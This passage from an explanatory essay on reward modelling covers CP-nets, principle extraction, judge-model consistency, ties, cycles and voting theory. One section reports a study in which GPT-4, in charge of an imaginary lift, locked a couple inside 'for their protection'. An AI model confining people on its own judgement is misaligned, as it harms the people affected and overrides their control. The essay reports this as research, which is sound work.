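- if the answer is correct, short is better than long
- if the answer is wrong, long is better than short, because a full explanation makes the error easier to spot.

These statements settle the comparison between b and c. Output b is better than a long wrong answer, since both are long and only b is correct. A long wrong answer is better than c, since both are wrong and c is short. By transitivity, b is better than c, even though the example contains no long wrong answer. The complete ranking has a and d at the top, then b, then c, which gives correctness priority over length without anyone having to state that priority.

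If she preferred short answers in both cases, this chain would not exist and b and c would remain incomparable. So whether her statements form a weak ordering depends on how she compares wrong answers of different lengths, which she may never have thought about.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking satisfies a CP-net if the dependencies between features don't run in a circle. Their proof requires a strict preference about each feature, and indifference can break the guarantee. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether answers are formal or casual, but prefers formal answers without jokes and casual ones with jokes. Read strictly, this means that

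formal without jokes ≻ formal with jokes ∼ casual with jokes ≻ casual without jokes ∼ formal without jokes

so a formal answer without jokes is better than itself. No ranking can satisfy these statements, even though they sound perfectly reasonable. She probably only meant that the jokes should suit the tone. One remedy that Boutilier and colleagues suggest is to treat tone and jokes as a single feature with four values, which costs her more statements.

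### Working out what the statements imply

A program can find the best possible answer from a CP-net without cycles in time proportional to the number of features. It goes through the features in order, starting with those that depend on no others, and gives each its preferred value.

The question in reward modelling is different, because the developer has two particular outputs and wants to know which is better. A program has to search for a chain of improvements from one to the other, changing one feature at a time, like the chain from c to b through a long wrong answer. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this problem is NP-hard even without circular dependencies, which means that no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues,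 2014) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. The proof translates planning problems into preference questions, since a plan is also a chain of single steps from a start to a goal.

These results are for the worst case. With ten yes/no features, a program can almost instantly list all 1,024 kinds of answer and all 5,120 comparisons between kinds that differ in one feature. A bigger obstacle for language models is that people's statements don't come with a fixed list of features. Developers therefore give the statements to a judge model, which produces a verdict on b and c whether or not the statements imply one.

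### Compressing labels into principles

One way to test whether statements can stand in for comparisons is to start from the comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels that a judge model gives when it follows c)

Constitutional AI turns principles into labels, and their method runs in the other direction. It has five steps.

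1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or don't help to recover the labels, and keeps the n with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect votes.

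Findeis and colleagues describe the resulting principles as a lossy compression that is not unique. The principles also take up more bits than the labels. The study typically used 65 labelled pairs, whose labels take up 65 bits, while "select the more polite output" alone takes up 232 at eight bits per character. The principles save bits when they predict labels for new pairs.

On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o did about equally well with the extracted constitution and with a standard instruction to pick the better answer. This shows little about the constitution, because GPT-4o's default judgments already matched the labels. The researchers then reversed every label and extracted a new constitution. With it, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels in unseen pairs, compared with 27% under the standard instruction, so the constitution carried information that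 GPT-4o didn't supply. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many extracted principles fitted only the pair they came from. One principle was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general principles, kept the most typical one from each group, and in a second version derived principles from three similar pairs at once. The table gives the share of unseen labels that a judge recovered, including when it used an irrelevant constitution about matters such as preferring cats to dogs.

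| Labels | Irrelevant constitution | Original method | Best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from five known principles | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings | 47.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Anthropic's human harmlessness labels | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

A few sentences could recover preferences that came from five sentences. When people supplied the labels, the extracted principles did only about four percentage points better than irrelevant ones. Henneking and Beger point out that the two answers in these pairs often differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess the label.

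### One list of principles, several decision rules

Even a good list of principles doesn't determine a verdict when the principles conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by splitting Inverse Constitutional AI into three roles. A discoverer reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair, and either votes for one answer or marks the principle as not applicable. An executor then uses the whole list to produce one verdict per pair.

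Suppose the list contains "prefer correct answers", "prefer shorter answers" and "prefer concise wording", and the annotator compares b with c. The first principle favours b, and the other two favour c. An executor that counts votes picks c, the wrong answer. One that follows the most reliable principle probably picks b. A judge model given all three principles probably also picks b, because it has learned elsewhere that errors matter more than length.

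Clifford and colleagues combined three preference datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) with six language models, for 18 configurations. In each, they selected 30 principles and tested five executors on held-out pairs. They repeated this with refined principles, discarding weak candidates after a small trial and having a model rewrite mediocre ones using cases where those principles had succeeded and failed.

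| Executor | Labels recovered, original principles | Labels recovered, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model that reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Guessing would recover 50% of labels, but 100% isn't a realistic target because people disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 65% between annotators on this type of question. If a share q of people choose the more popular answer in a pair, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to average 0.65, q can average at most about 0.77. At that level of disagreement, a rule that doesn't know who gave the label can recover at most about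 77% of labels. The datasets here may differ, but a result of 65% is probably about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

The judge model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, although they used the same principles. Two unrelated methods with these accuracies would agree on about 53%, so the list constrains the verdicts but leaves many of them undetermined. Some of the disagreement came from poorly chosen principles. The researchers had selected each list so that majority voting would reproduce the labels on the training pairs. It recovered 69.5% of them, but much of that accuracy didn't carry over to new pairs.

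With refined principles, agreement between the two executors rose to 78.4%, and they became almost equally accurate at predicting what people had chosen. They still gave opposite verdicts on more than one pair in five, so a developer can't tell from accuracy which of them applies the constitution properly.

A mathematical result in the same paper shows how much the length of a description depends on the language. "Go with the majority" is four words in English, but an exact majority rule for 29 principles needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 end points as a decision tree, a chart of successive yes/no questions that ends in a verdict. A rule that takes the principles in a fixed order and uses the first that applies needs only 59. Clifford and colleagues suggest that this may be why the single decision tree did worse than voting, since any tree small enough to read is better suited to rules with a fixed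 priority.

The models also disagreed about individual principles. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Inconsistency within a single model could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, but some of it comes from reading the words differently. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0%.

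Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution and its executor should be evaluated together. They also propose that, before training, developers check whether verdicts change when they swap the executor or the annotator. If the verdict on a pair of outputs changes, the developer can treat the change as a sign that her principles are incomplete for that pair and revise them, instead of dismissing it as noise.

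### Rules that judges read differently

Ranking principles doesn't settle what each one means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are strictly ranked. During a virus lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift to protect them from harm. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there did more harm than good.

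The researchers then tested ordinary rules. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as requirements, so that "choose the response that…" became "your response must…". Five open models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

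Unanimity is a strict standard. If five judges each independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about half of all cases. The rewriting may also have added disagreement, because two judges can agree that one answer is more respectful than another and still disagree on whether either is respectful enough.

He and colleagues tested two remedies from law on 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes/no verdicts is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. The first remedy gave every judge the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or in light of its purpose. They tried 12 methods on the five most disputed rules, and judges without guidance disagreed the most or nearly the most. The methods that helped varied from rule to rule.

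The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that led a single judge to the same verdict under all 12 methods. For five rules, the average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to one dissenting verdict out of twelve. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

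Some of the new rules are easier to agree on because they require less. A response originally had to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but after the revision it only had to avoid promoting or condoning them. All four answers to the factual question comply with the new rule, as does almost any answer about geography or cooking, while a judge could reasonably doubt whether such an answer opposes torture. But a rule that nearly every answer satisfies can't rank many answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches what its author intended.

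### General principles leave more to the model

If careful wording can't remove the need for interpretation, a developer might instead write very little. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared two constitutions on the same prompts and answers. The first had four principles for each of five unwanted traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The second had nine principles that all expressed one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A language model used each constitution to label pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on the labels.

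For several traits, the largest reward model trained on the general principles was almost as good at preferring the harmless answer. It did worst on answers that insisted on the AI's own identity, choosing correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained on general principles with a wider range of prompts to be nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual constitution.

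The same 175-billion-parameter judge produced all the labels, but the researchers varied the size of the reward model trained on them. The general principles seemed to work only with the largest reward model, which also had 175 billion parameters, and not with the next largest, which had 52 billion. So although the constitution was only nine sentences long, the preference relation behind it was too complex for a 52-billion-parameter model to learn well. Part of the difficulty came from the subject, since reward models trained on the specific principles also improved abruptly between these two sizes.

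Kundu and colleagues write that such a short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model".

### Choosing a context, then judging

Often the missing piece is a fact about the situation. Whether 40 or 120 words is better depends on whether the reader is in a hurry, and the prompt may not reveal it. Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task into choosing a context and judging the answers within it. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, Δ̂ the model's estimate, c the true context (here a situation, not the output c) and ĉ the context that the model assumes. They show that

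|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it knew the context. The second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. Suppose the reader is in a hurry, so a is better than b by 2 points. The model would estimate 1.5 points for such a reader, but it assumes a reader who wants an explanation and estimates −1. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 would remain if the model knew the context and 2.5 comes from assuming the wrong one.

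A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which output is preferred, but the context itself is harder to choose. In the extreme case, the context is "the preferred answer is a". Judging is then trivial, but finding this context is as hard as the original problem. The same applies to principles. A list with one principle for every pair would be no simpler than the labels.

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues generated more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred answer depends entirely on the context. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better opening depends on whether the essay should cover nutrition and history or the food industry. Without a context, models could only guess. GPT-4 Turbo was right 90.1% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion and 74.8% of the time when given a description of the user's situation. A 7-billion-parameter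 reward model they trained on such examples reached 98.5% and 96.2%, respectively.

They also tested whether one text could cover many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs as five imaginary users would, each with a written profile. The trained reward model matched 52.8% of these labels without a profile and 80.3% with the real one. It matched 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two of the user's labels, and 76.2% with one inferred from 32. This greatly reduces the number of items to collect. But each imaginary user's preferences came from a short text, so a short text could certainly describe them, which may not be true of the preferences behind human labels.

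### When background knowledge may fill the gaps

Defenders of written principles can reply that nobody expects a sentence to contain everything. A new employee told to "keep answers short" knows without being told that a short wrong answer is no good. Caputo's comparison with courts supports this reply. When several readings of the law fit earlier decisions equally well, judges choose between them, as a normal part of their work, by considerations such as justice or policy. On this view, a judge model that ranks c last is applying "shorter is better" as its author meant it, and a disagreement with a mechanical vote means only that the vote is a poor way to read principles.

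The reply is convincing for b and c, where almost everyone would fill the gap the same way. It is weaker for a and b, where people want different things. Courts also have safeguards that He and colleagues find missing from constitutional AI. Judges follow earlier decisions, and higher courts can overturn their readings.

A model that uses background knowledge legitimately, to fill gaps in a statement, should still follow the text where it is clear. The evidence that models do this is mixed. When given a constitution that reversed its usual preferences, GPT-4o followed it about two thirds of the time. Pitis and colleagues told models that the task was to collect bad examples and that they should rate poor answers higher. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo still preferred the ordinarily better answer in 30.9% of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 did so in 86.5%, which suggests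 that its usual preferences mostly overrode the instruction.

If different judge models draw on knowledge that people share, they should also fill the gaps in similar ways. Models agree about 72% of the time on single principles, which suggests that they do so only partly.

The most direct test would be to have the person who wrote the principles label 200 pairs that they leave open, without showing her labels to the judge model, and count how often the model's choices match hers. A second person should label the same pairs, because if the model's choices match hers no more often than a stranger's do, the model has supplied only common opinion and no information about what she meant. Two hundred labels would be enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about seven percentage points. Labelling them would add to the work of writing the principles, but the total would still be far less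 than the work of producing the tens of thousands of labels that reward modelling usually takes.

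## Whether the judgements form a weak ordering

Every ranking a reward model produces is a weak ordering, even if the judgements behind it were not. Suppose a judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. A developer can still fit scores to these judgements, but the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score, so the judge's preferences become ties. A consistent ranking from a reward model is therefore no evidence that the judgements were consistent.

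Of the 729 ways to compare four outputs in pairs, only 75 are weak orderings. The other 654 break down as follows.

| Kind of record | Number | Example with three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ordering | 75 | a over b, b over c, a over c |
| Preferences are transitive but ties are not | 144 | a over b, c tied with both |
| Preferences are not transitive, but there is no cycle | 324 | a over b, b over c, a tied with c |
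| At least one cycle of preferences | 186 | a over b, b over c, c over a |

Cycles are the best-known failure, but the other 468 failures all involve a tie. Real judges don't answer at random, so the counts measure how much the assumption excludes, not how often people violate it.

### Differences too small to matter

Suppose a judge prefers shorter correct answers but ignores differences of less than 20 words. She ties a 40-word answer with a 55-word one, and the 55-word answer with a 70-word one, but she prefers the 40-word answer to the 70-word one. Her ties are not transitive, although each judgement is sensible.

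R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, described such preferences in 1956 and called them semiorders. In his example, each cup of coffee in a long series has one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so a person is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she may still prefer a cup with one lump to a cup with five.

A semiorder has a score s and a threshold t behind it:

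x ≻ y exactly when s(x) − s(y) ≥ t

For the judge above, s is minus the number of words and t is 20. Of the 144 records in the table whose preferences are transitive but whose ties are not, 108 fit a rule of this kind. A defender of scores can accept semiorders more easily than the other failures, because the judgements still come from a real ranking, and the developer goes wrong only if she reads "tie" as "exactly equal".

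### Incomparability recorded as a tie

A judge who can't weigh correctness against brevity may prefer output a to output b but be unable to compare either with c. If the form has a tie button, she presses it for both comparisons with c. A judge who sees a difference in quality only when it exceeds some threshold would leave the same record if she placed c between a and b, within the threshold of each.

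A developer can tell a near-tie from incomparability by shortening c. If c is only too close to call, the person will eventually prefer it as it gets much shorter. An exact tie would break as soon as c lost a single word. If the outputs are incomparable, c is still wrong even at five words, and the person still can't say whether its brevity makes up for the error.

Treating such gaps as ties can distort the scores. Suppose three people in four prefer a to b, everyone presses "tie" for the two comparisons with c, and the developer counts each tie as half a win for each side. With the same number of labels for every pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.34 for a, 0 for c and −0.34 for b. The difference between the scores of a and b shrinks from 1.10 to 0.69, and c, the wrong answer, ranks above b, a correct one, even though nobody said that c was better than b.

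### What a single score leaves out

Some gaps in the ordering may be worth keeping. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people hold several values that don't always share a scale. For example, a person may be unable to compare staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty with moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedoms. A single score can't express this incomparability. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that scores can only approximate what people prefer.

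Economists have a standard argument that a rational person would fill such gaps. Someone who prefers a to b, and can compare neither with c, might swap a for c and then c for b. She had no objection to either swap, but she ends up with b, which she likes less than a. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, so after swapping a for c she would refuse b. If this reply works, a developer can't justify filling the gaps by claiming that any rational person would.

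They also see a risk in filling these gaps. An AI system with a complete ranking of careers might steer people towards the one it ranks highest before they have formed a preference of their own. A chatbot trained on a score that slightly favours emigration would likewise lean towards recommending it, even if the labellers had been unable to decide.

The argument is weaker for the factual question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a narrow task. Few people would take long to choose between a correct answer and a slightly shorter wrong one.

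In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a preference ordering, like a bare label, leaves out people's reasons. A person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. This separate objection would apply even if every judgement fitted a weak ordering.

In the same paper, Edelman and colleagues also object that written constitutions leave too much to interpretation. They want richer models that record how values support one another and which social practices give them meaning, but they concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They make a good case that orderings lose information, but they can't yet show that restoring it would make a reward model work better.

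### How often judge models break transitivity

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three language models in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities it gave. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then repeated the count without this band. The table gives the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts.

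| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One much better than two similar ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar ones much better than the third | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

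Cycles were rare. Without the tie band, both models produced them less than 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge that tossed a coin for every pair. Most of the non-transitivity involves ties, and a tie band can create it even when the verdicts come from a perfectly consistent score. For example, if a beats b with probability 0.52 and b beats c with probability 0.52, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a beats c with probability 0.54. The band turns the first two results into ties but leaves the third as a win.

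GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few cycles without the band, but it was not a good judge. Its verdicts depended mainly on which answer came first, and averaging over both orders gave most pairs a score close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined the preferences that remained. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good.

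Position bias also had a large effect on GPT-4-Turbo's results. When the three models being compared were similar, it gave the same three verdicts after the answers were reordered on only 217 of the 805 instructions. Its verdicts were non-transitive on one of those 217, and on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but in this comparison only one instruction supports that claim. Splitting the instructions this way also doesn't isolate the effect of position, because answers of similar quality probably make a judge both more sensitive to order and less consistent in other ways.

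Changing the judge's prompt didn't eliminate non-transitivity. A checklist of yes/no questions reduced the number of non-transitive instructions from 68 to 64. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its verdicts depended less on the order of the outputs, but the number of non-transitive instructions rose to 153. One likely reason is that written reasoning pushes each verdict close to 0 or 1, so two conflicting verdicts average out to a tie. Without the band, giving the reasoning judge an explicit tie option raised the number from 47 to 92.

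### When position bias looks like a threshold

Position bias can turn a consistent score into non-transitive ties. Suppose a judge model favours shorter answers but gives the answer shown first a bonus worth 20 words. It picks whichever answer comes first when comparing 40 words with 55, or 55 with 70, but it picks the 40-word answer over the 70-word one in either order. If the developer treats a pair as tied when swapping the order changes the verdict, the result is the same semiorder as for a person who ignores small differences.

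Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, counted reversed verdicts by graphing seven models' answers to each question. They drew an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner, and arrows in both directions for a tie. They then identified groups of at least three answers where following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other, excluding groups where all the answers tie. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 67.96% of answers belonged to such a group.

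The measure exaggerates how inconsistent any one judge is, so this result doesn't mean that two thirds of the verdicts were contradictory. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it ties the best with the worst. The tie joins the two ends of the ranking into a loop, so all seven answers form one group and the measure is 100%. Yet 20 of the 21 verdicts fit the ranking, and only 5 of the 35 possible sets of three answers are non-transitive. The measure is still useful for comparing judges.

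Yu and colleagues also tried to make the judge more consistent by filtering its training data. Within each group, they ranked the answers by how many others each had beaten or tied with, and deleted the verdicts that conflicted with this ranking, about a fifth of the total. For a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the remaining verdicts, 50.50% of answers were in non-transitive groups, compared with 64.28% for a judge trained on all of them. Deleting a random fifth made little difference. However, deleting the conflicting verdicts raised the judge's agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

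### Telling noise from structure

Defenders of fitted scores reply that many cycles are accidents. A judge can follow a single score and still make mistakes, and some combinations of mistakes form a cycle. Under the scores fitted earlier, people choose a over b with probability 3/4, b over c with probability 9/10 and a over c with probability 27/28. If a developer collects one verdict for each pair, the three verdicts form a cycle 4.8% of the time, or 25% of the time if the three outputs are equally good. On this view, fitting a score usefully averages out such errors.

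Some of Xu and colleagues' results support this reply. When they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. A cycle appeared when they used one randomly ordered verdict per comparison instead of the average of four. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to all pairs of models also matched a ranking based on human votes slightly better than win rates against one fixed opponent did (rank correlations of 0.964 and 0.950). But each of these scores averages over hundreds of a model's answers, and a reward model has to score single outputs.

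A developer can test whether a cycle is accidental by repeating the comparisons. If she collects nine verdicts per pair in the example above and takes the majority, the chance of an accidental cycle falls from 4.8% to about 1 in 20,000. A cycle that reflects how the judge compares the outputs would persist. She also has to check each order and wording separately, because repetition doesn't remove a fixed bias either.

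Ordinary human labels rarely show whether preferences form cycles, because each output usually appears in only one comparison and a cycle needs at least three outputs compared with one another. If labellers rank several answers at once, the ranking format rules out cycles. Judge models are easier to study because they can compare the same pairs thousands of times.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items on each of four tasks. The models chose which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated the comparisons, using four wordings of the question and both orders of each pair, and always required a choice.

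They tested strong stochastic transitivity. If a judge chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if it chooses x over y 75% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, it must choose x over z at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would fall short by 30 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition, as does any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each.

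The researchers averaged this shortfall over all sets of three items and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 datasets simulated from the best fit possible with a single score. The observed shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task, even when they held the wording and order fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model's comparisons of cities to more than 9 for another's moral choices.

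A shortfall can occur without a cycle. If a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time, the majority verdicts still rank a first, b second and c third. The test therefore rejects "one score plus independent noise", which is a stronger assumption than a weak ordering. The models also produced some cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

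### Several orderings in one judge

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose a judge follows "correct first, then shorter" in 60% of comparisons and "shorter first, then correct" in the other 40%. Both rules rank output a above b, but only the first ranks a and b above c. The judge therefore always prefers a to b, and prefers each of them to c 60% of the time. If the judge were using a single score, a should beat c more often than b does, because a always beats b. Instead, a and b beat c equally often, even though the judge has made no errors.

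To look for such mixtures, the researchers fitted a model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, each with its own weight and some random choices. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one set had nearly all the weight. In the others, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single set of scores. The gains were largest for moral choices and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

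This is reasonable evidence that some inconsistency has structure, but weaker evidence that it comes from several orderings. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings reliably and did worse with five, so the highest estimates are the least certain. It also can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across items. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed the single-score test on cities even though the mixture needed only one ordering, so something other than several orderings must explain that failure.

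Structure isn't always worth preserving either. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest American city in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is actually 19th. The extra orderings here are systematic mistakes. On moral questions, extra orderings may correspond to values that people hold. The same method found three orderings in human votes on the moral dilemmas, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, though these may belong to different voters.

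### Models with room for ties

Real-valued scores almost never tie exactly. Answers a and d have different wording, so a reward model might give them 3.2967 and 3.3012. If scores can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. At low numerical precision, rounding does make some scores equal, but that doesn't indicate that the answers are equally good. Xu and colleagues introduced their tie band because averages of exactly 0.5 hardly ever occurred.

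Statisticians found a better solution long ago by giving ties a probability of their own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one version in 1967. With u for an output's strength, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and a number θ of at least 1,

P(a over b) = u(a) / (u(a) + θ·u(b))

The probability that b is preferred to a has the same form with a and b swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the formula is Bradley–Terry. In terms of scores, a wins only if its noisy score exceeds b's by more than log θ, so this is Luce's threshold with noise added.

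In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed making ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(tie) = ν√(u(a)u(b)) / (u(a) + u(b) + ν√(u(a)u(b)))

His formula divides the remaining probability between a and b in proportion to their strengths. The table shows both formulas applied to the strengths fitted earlier, 27 for a and d, 9 for b and 1 for c. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, equally strong outputs tie a third of the time under both formulas.

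| Pair | Rao–Kupper: first wins, tie, second wins | Davidson: first wins, tie, second wins |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| a and b | 60%, 26%, 14% | 52%, 30%, 17% |
| a and c | 93%, 5%, 2% | 81%, 16%, 3% |

A developer trains a reward model on ties by using the negative logarithm of the tie probability as the loss for each pair labelled as a tie. This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a tie between a and d pulls their scores together. The researchers who discarded most of their comparisons of legal answers as ties could have trained on them this way. In 2024 Jinsong Liu and colleagues trained reward models with a formula of the Rao–Kupper type, and Jinghong Chen and colleagues built both formulas into direct preference optimization.

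Both formulas still give each output a single score, so they can't represent a cycle. A tie recorded because two outputs are incomparable pulls their scores together just as a true tie does.

### Models with room for cycles

The general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, can represent cycles because it gives each output a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, output x has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of preferring x to y is σ(s), where

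s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every output, s is x₁ − y₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model again. But the developer can also fit a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). Then s(a, b), s(b, c) and s(c, a) all equal 0.87, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each about 70% of the time. Longer lists can represent any pattern of winning probabilities between 0 and 1. The model still needs little compute, since it processes each output once and compares outputs with simple arithmetic.

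A general preference model's ability to represent cycles is an advantage only if the cycles are worth keeping. If the model is trained on the verdicts of a position-biased judge, it could reproduce cycles created by the bias, which a single score for each output would remove. A cycle also leaves no best output to train towards, so the developer needs another rule, such as one from voting theory. A preference probability of 50% still doesn't show whether two outputs are equally good or incomparable.

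Recording incomparability requires a representation that can leave two outputs unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest separate scores for separate values, or intervals instead of single scores. With intervals, one output is better than another only if its lowest score is above the other's highest. If a scores 3, b scores 2 and c's interval runs from 1 to 4, then a is better than b, and c is incomparable with both. A developer could leave the pairs that include c out of training, or have the chatbot show both answers and let the user decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

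## What happens when several principles or people are combined

A group of judges may lack a consistent weak ordering even if each judge has one. The judges can be people who want different things or principles that favour different outputs. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle in a constitution as a voter who compares outputs by that principle alone. This lets them apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one decision.

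### How consistent principles can form a cycle

Suppose that output b has the friendliest wording, c is less friendly and a is curt. Three principles rank them as follows.

| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first, then shorter | a | b | c |
| Shorter | c | a | b |
| Friendlier | b | c | a |

Two of the three principles rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although no single principle's ranking does. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to this cycle gives all three answers the same score, as it does for a cycle in one judge's verdicts. The reward then doesn't separate the wrong answer c from the correct ones, even though one of the principles ranks answers by correctness first.

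Voting theorists have devised many ways to break a cycle, and these can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called x, y and z.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | x, y, z |
| 4 | x, z, y |
| 9 | y, z, x |
| 4 | z, x, y |
| 2 | z, y, x |

Option x beats y by 12 votes to 11, y beats z by 13 to 10, and z beats x by 15 to 8. Three well-known voting rules each give a different winner.

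- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Option z wins with 25 points, ahead of y with 24 and x with 20.
- Instant run-off voting removes the option with the fewest first places, which is z. Option x then beats y.
- Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, x over y. The other two majorities put y first, then z, then x.

So a developer who knows every voter's full ranking still has to choose a rule for combining the rankings. That choice can change the result, just as different composition rules led to opposite verdicts from the same list of principles.

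### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid this kind of trouble entirely. His theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
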